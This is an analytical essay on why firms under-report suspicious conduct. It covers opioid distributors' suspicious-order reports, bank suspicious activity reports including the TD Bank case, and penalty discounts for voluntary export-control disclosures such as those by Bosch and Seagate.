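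The penalty came slowly. The DEA tried to suspend the company's registrations immediately in May 2018, but the company obtained a temporary restraining order and the agency withdrew the suspension within weeks. An administrative law judge recommended revocation in August 2019, but the DEA did not order it until May 2023, and then settled. In February 2024 the DEA announced that the company would forfeit $19 million, surrender one of its two registrations, and accept five years of heightened reporting requirements. The forfeiture comes to about $1,600 for each of the 12,000 orders originally counted. A distributor watching the case could reasonably conclude that it would have years of sales before paying any penalty.

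### Comparing firms in Missouri

A distributor may report far fewer suspicious orders than another because its customers place fewer of them. A July 2018 report by Senator Claire McCaskill, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, allows a partial test of this explanation. Becker's ASC Review's *McKesson, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health flooded Missouri with 1.6B opioid doses* summarises its figures for 2012 to 2017. McKesson and AmerisourceBergen each shipped about 650 million doses into Missouri, which leaves roughly 300 million of the 1.6 billion total for Cardinal Health. McKesson filed more than 16,000 suspicious order reports, while AmerisourceBergen filed 244.

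McKesson filed one report for about every 40,000 doses, and AmerisourceBergen one for every 2.7 million. The two firms sold the same quantity in the same state, so differences between their customers are unlikely to explain a 65-fold gap. AmerisourceBergen's explanation was that it investigated every order its software held, rather than reporting them all. The law allows this if the investigations are real, which the government disputes.

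The gap does not show that McKesson's reports were more accurate. McKesson may have reported thousands of harmless orders to protect itself, and the number of reports does not show whether it shipped the drugs anyway. The gap also does not show how many suspicious orders there were. An estimate would require examining a sample of orders from each firm, including those that neither firm held, and comparing them with what the pharmacies turned out to be doing.

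AmerisourceBergen's national figures are better evidence on one point, because they compare the same firm at different times. Customers are very unlikely to have become honest enough between 2014 and 2017 to explain a hundredfold drop in suspicious order reports, and the government says the firm changed its software during that period.

| Firm and area | Period | Suspicious order reports | Source |
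|---|---|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen, national | 2013 and 2014 | More than 35,000 each year | Department of Justice |
| AmerisourceBergen's main distribution business, national | 2017 | Fewer than 350 | Department of Justice |
| Its two main competitors, national | 2017 | About 200,000 and 40,000 | Department of Justice |
| Morris & Dickson | January 2014 to May 2018 | 3 | DEA |
| McKesson, Missouri | 2012 to 2017 | More than 16,000 | Becker's ASC Review |
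| AmerisourceBergen, Missouri | 2012 to 2017 | 244 | Becker's ASC Review |

Even the two competitors differed from each other by a factor of five in 2017.

### What changed the penalties

For years, the DEA's most feared sanction was an immediate suspension. In 2007 the agency stopped AmerisourceBergen's distribution centre in Orlando from selling any controlled drugs, after finding that it had shipped more than 3.8 million doses of hydrocodone to rogue internet pharmacies. Such a suspension takes effect before any hearing and blocks a distributor's sales to honest customers as well as suspect ones. The company settled that June and promised a new monitoring system.

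In April 2016 Congress made this sanction harder to use. To impose it, the DEA already had to find an "imminent danger" to public health or safety. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act defined that phrase as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse would occur without the suspension. That is difficult to show about a distributor, whose drugs pass through a pharmacy before they reach anyone. The Act also let companies offer a plan to correct their failures before the DEA revoked a registration. These changes may have weakened the motive to report, but they cannot explain AmerisourceBergen's new software, which the company began designing two years earlier.

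The SUPPORT Act of October 2018 wrote the duty to report suspicious orders into statute, where previously it had appeared only in a regulation. It also raised the maximum civil penalty for each unreported opioid order from $16,864 to $109,374. For 10,000 unreported orders, the maximum rose from about $169 million to about $1.1 billion. The penalty applies to distributors that "negligently" fail to report as well as those that refuse, so a firm that never looked for suspicious orders can owe as much as one that found them and didn't report them. If courts can recognise a negligent search, this is close to the rule one would choose to remove a firm's incentive not to look.

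Insurance Journal (2023) reported that in November 2023 Judge Gerald Pappert, who was hearing the AmerisourceBergen case in Philadelphia, ruled that the government could seek penalties only for reports missed after the SUPPORT Act took effect and moved the duty into the statute. The government had sought penalties back to 2014. The software redesign and the collapse in reports by 2017 therefore fall outside the penalty period, although the government can still pursue later failures. Under the ruling, a distributor that failed to report an order between April 2016 and October 2018 faced no civil penalty for it, at a time when the DEA also had less power to suspend shipments. Firms could not have been sure of this then, and some had already paid to settle such claims.

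This appears to be the main ruling in the case so far, and it did not decide whether the allegations are true. When the DEA announced the suit, it said the government must prove them by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely true than not.

The three largest distributors also changed their own controls under a national settlement with states and local governments, which took effect in 2022. The distributors were to pay about $21 billion of the $26 billion total, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson the rest. The settlement requires the distributors to send data to a shared clearinghouse, which combines each pharmacy's purchases from all three. An independent monitor checks their compliance. Sales staff may not decide whether an order is suspicious, and compliance staff's pay may not depend on sales of controlled drugs.

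Each of these terms addresses a weakness that the government describes at AmerisourceBergen. The Fort Lee pharmacy was buying fentanyl products from five wholesalers in late 2017, so no single supplier could see its total purchases. A clearinghouse can reveal some of this splitting, though not purchases from distributors outside the settlement. It may also reduce the advantage of taking on a pharmacy that a competitor has just refused, because the new supplier would find it harder to claim ignorance. Separating compliance from sales means that individual employees no longer lose a bonus by reporting a customer.

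There seems to be no public measure of whether the reports have improved as a result. A higher count would not be enough to show improvement. Better evidence would be the share of reports that led the DEA to a pharmacy it did not already suspect, or the share of convicted pharmacies that their distributors had reported before the conviction. Individuals also face a more credible threat of prosecution, because prosecutors convicted the former chief executive of another distributor, Rochester Drug Cooperative.

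### The distributors' defence

Distributors say nobody told them what "unusual" meant. AmerisourceBergen called the rules "hopelessly vague" when it asked Pappert to dismiss the suit, according to Legal Newsline's *Amerisource Bergen attacks 'profoundly flawed' DOJ opioid lawsuit*. The objection has some merit, because the rule sets no numerical threshold and the DEA itself miscounted unusual orders when it charged Morris & Dickson.

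The DEA did give distributors some guidance. In 2006 and 2007 it sent them letters with 14 examples of suspicious customer behaviour, and in April 2008 it showed Morris & Dickson's president which of the company's customers looked abnormal. Legal Newsline's *Court trims the federal government's opioid lawsuit against Amerisource Bergen* reports that Pappert rejected the vagueness argument. Vagueness is also a poor excuse for failing to report orders that the company's own reviewers had rejected as suspicious.

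The lack of feedback is a stronger point. Morris & Dickson presented its monitoring system to DEA officials in August 2016, almost two years before the agency tried to shut down its sales. Louis Milione, who then ran the DEA's diversion division, later testified that the company's president had seemed sincere at the meeting. Milione was testifying for the company, whose compliance system he had been hired to improve, and he later returned to the DEA as its second-in-command. If the DEA neither answers reports nor acts on them, as Cencora says happened with some of its pharmacies, an honest distributor loses a customer without stopping the diversion. The DEA's neglect of its own sales database makes Cencora's account easier to believe. But distributors could not know in advance which reports the DEA would ignore, and the DEA could not connect orders placed with several suppliers if the suppliers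 didn't report them.

Cencora also argues that the DEA controlled the whole supply. The agency sets annual quotas on how much of each opioid manufacturers may produce, and no pharmacy may buy controlled drugs without a DEA registration. A lower quota might well have reduced diversion, but by limiting the total supply, including drugs for patients in pain, and it would not have identified the pharmacies breaking the law. Registration is also a weak test of a customer, since the suspicious order rule applies only to customers who are already registered.

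A mistaken refusal can hurt patients. The Fort Lee pharmacy said it served cancer patients, and one of the fentanyl products it wanted is approved only for severe flare-ups of cancer pain. A real cancer pharmacy would also buy an unusual mix of drugs. A distributor therefore has good reason to investigate before refusing an order, and the rule allows it to report an order, check it and then ship it. AmerisourceBergen's policy was to reject every order it reported, so each report meant a lost sale and, if the suspicion was mistaken, a possible delay for patients.

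### Huntington and the duty to the public

The distributors' greatest success in court came in West Virginia. Huntington and surrounding Cabell County had sued McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen in 2017 for creating a public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to a whole community. The trial judge, David Faber, ruled for the companies in 2022, finding that they had acted in "good faith", according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025). AmerisourceBergen cited the decision in its reply to the Justice Department as proof that its controls had complied with the law.

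The appeal went to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia. In its *Order Certifying Question* (2024), the court asked the state's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance. The state court declined to answer, so the federal judges had to predict what it would say. In October 2025 they held that the effects of "over-distribution" could be a nuisance, as Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025) reported, and threw out the companies' victory. According to Legal Newsline, they also thought Faber had read the distributors' duties under federal drug law too narrowly.

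The decision sent the case back to the district court without finding the companies liable. The district court must reconsider whether their conduct was too remote from the harm. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) explains that the court must look at how that conduct interacted with what others in the supply chain did, and whether the distributors could have foreseen it. Doctors wrote the prescriptions and pharmacies filled them. Much of the case will therefore depend on how far a distributor's failure to investigate or report made the later harm possible.

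A federal penalty depends on how many orders a distributor failed to report, which the government must establish from records the distributor may not have kept. Huntington and Cabell County are instead asking for a $2.5 billion programme to repair the damage, and the Fourth Circuit concluded that state law would allow a court to make the companies pay for such a programme. A distributor that expects to pay for the damage has more reason to prevent diversion, even if nobody could prove which orders it failed to report.

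## Reports without a lost sale: banks and suspicious activity

A drug distributor usually loses the sale when it reports an order as suspicious, but an American bank can report a customer to the Treasury and keep serving that customer. If lost sales are a large part of why firms stay silent, banks should report much more readily than distributors. US financial firms do file millions of suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year, but many of those reports may be of little use, and one of the country's ten largest banks left most of its transactions unmonitored for six years.

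### From alert to report

A SAR often begins with an alert from monitoring software, for example about a series of cash deposits just under $10,000. A bank must file a separate currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Launderers sometimes split up their deposits to avoid this report, a crime called structuring. After an alert, the bank checks whether the customer has an innocent explanation. If it still has reason to suspect a crime, it must file a SAR, normally within 30 days. Under the rule in the eCFR, a bank that finds ongoing laundering must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Banks must keep the documents supporting a SAR for five years and give them to investigators who ask.

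Because SARs are confidential, a bank must refuse to produce one even in response to a subpoena in a lawsuit, but it may discuss the underlying facts. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a September 2026 joint statement in which regulators told banks they may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that they closed an account over suspected fraud. A customer could guess a good deal from such a conversation, but the bank may not confirm that it filed a report.

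The bank's legal protection for filing extends to its employees and to voluntary reports. It covers only the disclosure, so a bank that knowingly helps a customer launder money is still liable for that offence even if it files a SAR.

The bank does not have to close the account, so regulators also give guidance on repeat reports about customers who stay. Under the timetable in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank files its first report by day 30 and a second report, covering the next 90 days of activity, by day 150.

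A bank has much more reason to report a customer if it can usually keep that customer afterwards. In the earlier example, a firm with $100 million of profit at stake and a 10% chance of detection would report only if the penalty for silence exceeded $900 million, even with full amnesty. Suppose a bank has the same profit at stake and the same chance of detection, but keeps the customer after 19 reports out of 20. Reporting then costs it an average of $5 million in lost profit. Silence costs it an average of $10 million before any penalty, because it would lose the customer if the authorities found out for themselves, so the bank does better to report even if the penalty is zero.

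### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that when banks lose little by reporting, heavy fines for missed reports can lead them to report so much that investigators learn less. A bank pays a fine if the government prosecutes a laundering case that the bank did not report, but it faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The bank is never certain which customers are innocent. It also cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so in the model investigators see only whether it filed one.

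The 2006 draft by Takáts gives the formulas, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering. The bank can examine a transaction for $18, and its examination gives the right answer 90% of the time. It will therefore flag 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 legal ones. A report costs it $100 in staff time, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering any laundering that the bank doesn't report. The best choice for the bank then depends on the fine:

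| Fine per missed report | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Share of reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4,000 | Examines nothing | 0 | None |
| $4,000 to $82,000 | Reports what it flags | 180 | 50% |
| Above $82,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% |

The upper limit on the fine comes from the 820 transactions that look innocent. Ten of them are laundering, so any one of them has a 1.2% chance of being laundering and about a 0.12% chance of being laundering that the bank is fined for not reporting. Once the fine exceeds $82,000, filing a report for $100 costs the bank less on average than risking the fine.

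If investigators have time to look into 100 reports, they can expect to find 50 launderers when the bank reports selectively but 10 when it reports everything, which is no better than choosing transactions at random. In Takáts's model, too, very high fines produce no more prosecutions than no fines at all.

Takáts proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. A $100 fee in the example would raise the upper limit to $164,000, though the fine needed to make the bank look at all would also rise, from $4,000 to $6,000. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which makes a missed report riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If the chance of discovery in the example doubled, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $41,000.

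Takáts's model leaves out lost sales by setting the bank's income from the transaction to zero. For a drug distributor, the lost sale works like a very large reporting fee. It discourages accurate reports as well as pointless ones, and it is highest for the customers who buy the most. A regulator that removes this loss should therefore expect more reports of both kinds.

Some evidence suggests that American banks have over-reported suspicious activity. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew about twice as fast after 2001 as before, while money-laundering prosecutions declined from their 1999 peak. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the figures are national totals over a few years, and the September 2001 attacks changed what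 investigators worked on in that period, so the fall in prosecutions may have other causes.

Better evidence comes from *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections with those of other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, particularly when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones. Takáts's model allows for this when penalties start low, but the Italian results count against assuming that any further pressure only adds uninformative reports.

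### How many reports anyone uses

US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.19 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Firms such as casinos, brokers and money transmitters filed the rest.

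There seems to be no official figure for the share of SARs that investigators use. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on this. The nearest measure is for currency transaction reports, which are simpler. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This percentage should not be applied to SARs, which are probably more useful because a bank files one only when something looks wrong.

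According to FinCEN, about 20,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025, or 0.4% of the total, included people under investigation in five FBI programmes covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organised crime. This is a rough lower bound on the share of reports that are useful, because it leaves out every other agency and a report may become useful only years later, when its subject comes under investigation.

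The tax agency's criminal investigators (IRS-CI) publish more detail. They searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and the main subject appeared in a SAR in nearly 80% of their investigations, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a filing of any kind, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR. These investigators therefore use SARs much more often to learn about people they already suspect than to find new suspects.

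In Takáts's crying-wolf argument, investigators choose whom to pursue from an undifferentiated pile of reports, so each extra report makes the pile less informative. Real investigators can also search a database by name, and they and other authorised users did so nearly 64 million times in fiscal year 2025. A pointless report about someone else does little to hinder such a search. Excess reports probably do more damage where an agency hopes to learn of a crime for the first time, which is the main purpose of reporting rules for diverted goods.

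### TD Bank and the transactions it did not monitor

The national total of suspicious activity reports can be large even when a major bank monitors few of its transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to file accurate currency transaction reports, and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. From January 2018 to April 2024 it deliberately excluded from automatic monitoring most cheques, all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payroll and bill payments), and many other transaction types. Westfair Online reports the Justice Department's estimate that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

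Most of that money was presumably legitimate. But the bank could not report transactions its software never examined, and a supervisor who saw only its SARs would have learned nothing about them. In fiscal year 2024, while this was going on, US firms filed 4.7 million SARs. According to FinCEN, the ten largest filers accounted for about 45% of them, so a change in one large bank's software could change the national total even if crime stayed the same.

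The gap came from a budget rule that the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". The rule limited spending on anti-money-laundering work, as a senior Justice Department official explained in Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024). The department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes senior executives as putting the rule and a convenient "customer experience" ahead of known risks from January 2014 to October 2023. If a bank's business grows while its compliance budget does not, the bank has to check a smaller share of its transactions or check each one less carefully.

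So even when reporting doesn't lose a firm the sale, the firm still has an incentive not to look. TD Bank could have filed SARs and kept the customers it reported, but it would still have had to pay for software and staff to find them. Its choice to limit that spending resembles the thin staffing that the government alleges at AmerisourceBergen. The emphasis on convenience suggests that the bank also worried about losing business, perhaps from honest customers annoyed by questions and delays.

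In the criminal case, TD Bank agreed to forfeit about $452 million and pay a fine of about $1.43 billion (Morgan, 2024, *TD Bank pleads guilty and receives $1.8 billion in penalties*). Civil penalties raised the total to about $3 billion, and White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* lists a cap on assets and limits on expansion among the other terms. These restrictions may matter more than the fines to other banks deciding what to spend on monitoring, because they take away the business that saving on monitoring was meant to support. But the penalties came only after executives had held down costs for almost ten years.

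Takáts's remedy would not have helped here. Lower fines for missed reports make a bank more selective about what it reports, but they also give it less reason to monitor transactions. A regulator facing both problems needs separate penalties, a small one for an honest mistake about a single transaction and a large one for leaving whole categories unexamined.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US Treasury has concluded that it receives too many SARs of little value. One response was the October 2025 set of answers that contains the timetable for repeat reports. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said in the announcement by FinCEN (2025) that SARs should give law enforcement the most useful information, "not by overwhelming the system with noise". The answers leave the legal requirements unchanged but correct three habits that had grown up around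 them:

- A bank need not file a SAR just because a customer's cash transactions are close to $10,000. It needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the currency report.
- After filing a SAR, it need not carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued, as long as its ordinary monitoring would catch it.
- It need not document a decision not to file.

The second change looks the safest, since investigators who search for the customer will already find the first report. The third is riskier because if a bank stops writing down its reasons, examiners will struggle to tell a careful decision from a careless one, as happened with Morris & Dickson's drug orders.

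In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The proposal would let banks direct more of their resources to higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). Once a bank had properly established a programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* adds that they would normally have to give 30 days' notice. Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. All were still proposals in late October 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it became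 final, so banks are unlikely to work under it before late 2027.

The proposal comes close to Takáts's advice, because a bank that need not fear action over one missed report has less reason to file defensively. It would also keep penalties for "significant or systemic failures" (quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*), which surely include leaving 92% of transaction volume unmonitored. Smaller gaps are harder to judge. A bank that stops monitoring one type of payment can say that it has moved resources to higher risks, and the examiner would have to show that the decision was a serious failure and not a reasonable judgement. Much will depend on whether examiners still check what the monitoring software leaves out.

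Other changes affect what banks know about their customers. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. In November it proposed to stop requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, although banks could ask for more information where they saw a risk, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). With no government record of who owns most American companies, the bank's own record matters more. A final FinCEN rule has also postponed the SAR duty for investment advisers from 2026 to 2028.

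Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the 2025 answers as a response to longstanding industry requests to reduce the burden of filing. Credit unions have also long complained that they hear little about what happens to their reports. Baumann (2022), in *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions*, reported FinCEN's reply that it could not supply full data because it did not know how other agencies used the reports. Without that feedback, a bank has no good way to learn which of its reports were worth filing. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the April proposal does not address this lack of feedback. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic outside the industry, goes further and argues that the reports have become less valuable four years in a row, citing the small share of tax investigations that begin with one.

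Investigators defend the filings. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS-CI, called them "often the first signal that something isn't right" and said they help agents follow financial trails and build cases. He was speaking about the value of the data in general, not opposing the reforms. The tax agency's figures support his claim that the reports help build cases better than his claim that they are often the first signal, since most of its cases begin elsewhere. The figures still suggest that cutting reports would make some cases harder to build. A report that starts no investigation can supply the missing account number in a later one, and nobody can tell in advance which reports will do so.

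Regulators have continued to punish deliberate violations. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, which it had penalised once before, $125 million for wilful violations of the reporting law. A month earlier, New York's financial regulator obtained $50 million from Swedbank for withholding information from an investigation, not for any laundering. Both cases fit a system that punishes concealment severely but is lenient about honest mistakes.

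### What other industries could borrow

Confidentiality would help a seller that fears a customer's anger or a reputation for informing on its clients. It would help less if the customer could work out who made the report, for instance because only one supplier knew about an order. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking how the government uses the reports. Members of Congress have alleged that FinCEN and the FBI circulated broad search criteria and encouraged banks to report customers who matched them, according to Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans' bank accounts*. A customer wrongly reported in secret cannot correct the mistake. Takáts notes that even Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, was once falsely reported.

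Immunity from customers' lawsuits is easy to copy and probably worth having, but it lets a firm file baseless reports with almost no consequence. An agency could discourage such reports by charging a modest fee or, as the Treasury now does, by telling firms which kinds of report it doesn't want. Immunity also doesn't help a seller that mainly fears a report will expose its own violation. That seller needs leniency from the government, which risks letting a guilty firm off lightly.

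Separating the report from the decision to stop selling affects the firm's incentives most, but the harm it allows depends on the product. If a bank keeps a suspected launderer's account open, investigators can watch the money move and may be able to seize it later. Opioids are hard to recover once a pharmacy has sold them, and each further delivery can hurt someone. A supplier of such goods could instead report the order and hold the shipment for a fixed period while the authority decides whether to block it. The supplier would then lose the sale only if the authority agreed with its suspicion or the customer would not wait. But the authority would have to answer within days, which is doubtful given the DEA's record with distributors.

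## Lower penalties for coming forward: arms and export violations

Secrecy and immunity from customers' lawsuits help a bank that reports somebody else. An exporter that discovers its own violation has more to fear from the government, so American export agencies offer it a smaller penalty for coming forward. The State Department alone received more than 8,500 such disclosures between 2013 and 2021. Most disclosed violations appear to be minor, though, and a firm with a serious one can't be sure whether disclosing it will lead to a letter or a fine of $200 million.

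### How a firm discloses

The State Department controls exports of weapons and military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under section 127.12, *Voluntary disclosures*, the department may reduce the penalty for a firm that discloses a violation, and a failure to report counts against the firm. The firm should notify the department as soon as it discovers the violation, and then investigate. If the first notice is incomplete, the firm has 60 days to send a full account, according to NNSA's guide. The account must cover who was involved, whether they acted deliberately, and what the firm has done to prevent a repeat. A senior officer or other authorised official must certify that it is true. The department may then close the case, refer a suspected crime to investigators, or negotiate a consent agreement, a settlement that usually carries a fine and an outside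 audit.

Reporting is compulsory for unauthorised arms transfers to embargoed countries, such as China or Iran. Under section 126.1(e)(2), anyone who knows or has reason to know of such a transfer, actual or proposed, must tell the State Department immediately. The duty covers other people's sales as well as the firm's own. The commercial export rules, which cover AI chips, contain no such general duty.

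Under those commercial rules, BIS handles disclosures in two ways. A firm can report minor violations, such as filing errors, in a short summary, and can combine a quarter's worth in one submission. BIS generally responds within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action. For a significant violation, meaning one with an aggravating factor such as recklessness, the firm must promptly send a first notice and then conduct a thorough review, which BIS recommends extending back five years. If the firm submits its full account within 180 days, anything it finds during the review counts as disclosed on the date of the first notice, so it can come forward before it knows how serious the problem is. BIS can then close the case, send a warning letter, seek a penalty or refer the matter to prosecutors.

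A firm that discloses can also ask BIS to lift the ban on dealing in goods it knows are tied to a violation. For a seller with equipment already installed at a customer's site, this could offset a little of the lost business.

### What the discount is worth

BIS begins its calculation with a base penalty, which depends on whether the violation was egregious and whether the firm disclosed it. Since BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the guidelines, the limits have been:

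| Violation | Firm disclosed it | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the transaction | The full value of the transaction |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

The statutory maximum is usually twice the value of the transaction. Halving the penalty makes disclosure worthwhile only for a firm that thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%, even before it counts lost sales. If concealment would also lead BIS to treat the violation as egregious, the penalty with disclosure is a quarter of the penalty without it, and the threshold drops to 25%.

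BIS made that second possibility more likely in April 2023, when it began to count deliberate silence as an aggravating factor. Previously, a firm that stayed silent only lost its discount. DLA Piper's *BIS increases incentives for companies to report their own and others' export* (2023) explains that the agency was receiving many disclosures about minor matters and very few about serious ones. BIS wrote the change into its regulations with the 2024 rule.

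The Justice Department, which prosecutes wilful violations, has its own policy. On 10 March 2026 it issued the first agency-wide version, which replaced the separate policy for national security cases (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). Under the old policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem could expect a non-prosecution agreement without a criminal fine. The new outcome is a decision not to prosecute at all, which Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* calls materially better for companies. The company must still give up its profits from the violation, and it doesn't qualify if there are aggravating circumstances. It must also tell the Justice Department directly, because a disclosure only to BIS generally earns no credit from prosecutors.

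The threat of penalties for firms that don't report their violations has also become more credible. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts its civil penalties at $108 million in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024, although one $95 million case against the software company Cadence accounts for most of the rise. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further.

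### What disclosure bought in practice

| Firm and year | Did it disclose? | Outcome for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| ITT, 2007 | It filed reports that left out material facts | Guilty plea, $100 million |
| Seagate, 2023 | No | $300 million |
| RTX, 2024 | Yes, for most of the violations | $200 million, half of it suspended |
| Universities Space Research Association, 2025 | Yes | No prosecution |
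| Bosch, 2026 | Yes, before its own investigation was complete | No prosecution, about $36 million |
| Extreme Networks, 2026 | Yes, days before a press report | Non-prosecution agreement, about $2.5 million |

The Bosch case is the policy's clearest success. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the necessary licences. The goods were made abroad, but American rules applied because the factories' equipment derived from American technology. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bosch's export compliance team in the United States had only two employees, and that the company overlooked several inquiries from other firms that had spotted the problem.

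After Bosch disclosed the sales, BIS halved its penalty to $36.2 million and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Bosch also agreed to surrender its $11.4 million of profit, but each agency gave it credit for money paid to the other, so the total stayed at about $36.2 million. If it had kept quiet, it would have risked a fine of up to about $145 million. On fines alone, disclosure was the better choice only if Bosch thought its chance of being caught was above one in four. Bosch had good reason to think so, because several outsiders already knew enough to ask questions. It also faced possible prosecution.

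The hard drive maker Seagate sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives between August 2020 and September 2021, taking over the business of its two main competitors after they stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate maintained that its foreign-made drives fell outside the export rule, so it may not have thought it had anything to disclose. Lower penalties for self-reporting give a firm no reason to come forward if it has convinced itself that its sales are legal.

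Seagate's $300 million fine remains the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history, but it was only about 27% of the value of the sales. BIS said it was more than twice the company's net profit on them. Bosch paid 50% of the value of its sales and more than three times its pre-tax profit on them. The cases differ in other ways, and BIS revised its guidelines between them, but a lawyer advising an exporter could not cite these two fines as proof that disclosure lowers penalties.

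RTX, the defence company formerly called Raytheon Technologies, settled 750 alleged arms-export violations in August 2024. The allegations included employees carrying devices with controlled data into countries such as Iran and Russia. The State Department suspended half of the $200 million penalty on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance. At a maximum of about $1.2 million per violation, the department could have asked for more than $900 million, so RTX probably received a large discount, though it still paid more than most firms that disclosed nothing.

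A firm that reports its violations incompletely can be charged for the omissions. ITT, a leading supplier of night-vision equipment to the US military, pleaded guilty in 2007 to sending technical data abroad without a licence, including to China. The second charge was that it had left material facts out of reports it sent to the State Department. The risk of such a charge gives a firm with a great deal to hide a reason not to report unless it is ready to disclose everything.

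Extreme Networks missed the best outcome because it reported too late. Staff at its Russian subsidiary had sold networking equipment to a missile manufacturer and hidden the buyer's identity from the company's compliance team. A whistleblower raised part of the story in April 2022, and the company investigated. It told the Justice Department only in October, after a journalist called and days before the article appeared. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how the department refused to treat this as a timely disclosure but gave the company credit for its earlier investigation. Such "near-miss" cases receive 50% to 75% off the bottom of the usual range of fines. Extreme Networks paid the Justice and Treasury Departments about $2.5 million in total, more than five times its revenue from the sales.

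The near-miss discount encourages a firm to cooperate even after it has missed its chance to disclose, but it also makes waiting less risky. Extreme Networks' criminal fine was under $500,000, a small penalty for a six-month delay.

### Small confessions and large secrets

The State Department received 1,936 voluntary disclosures in fiscal year 2013 and 601 in 2021, according to GAO's *State Needs to Improve Compliance Data to Enhance Oversight of Defense Services* (2023). From late 2013 the government moved many less sensitive military items from the State Department's jurisdiction to BIS's. Fewer exports could then violate the State Department's rules, so the fall in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean that firms became less candid.

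Very few of these disclosures led to a fine. The State Department reached 16 consent agreements over the nine years, or one for every 534 disclosures. One agreement can cover many disclosures, as RTX's did, but even if each had covered 20, more than 96% of disclosures would have ended without a penalty. The published figures for BIS are old. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reports that 97% of the disclosures it resolved in fiscal year 2005 ended with a warning letter or a finding of no violation, as did 100% in 2006. By 2009, BIS was receiving about 200 disclosures a year, according to FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*.

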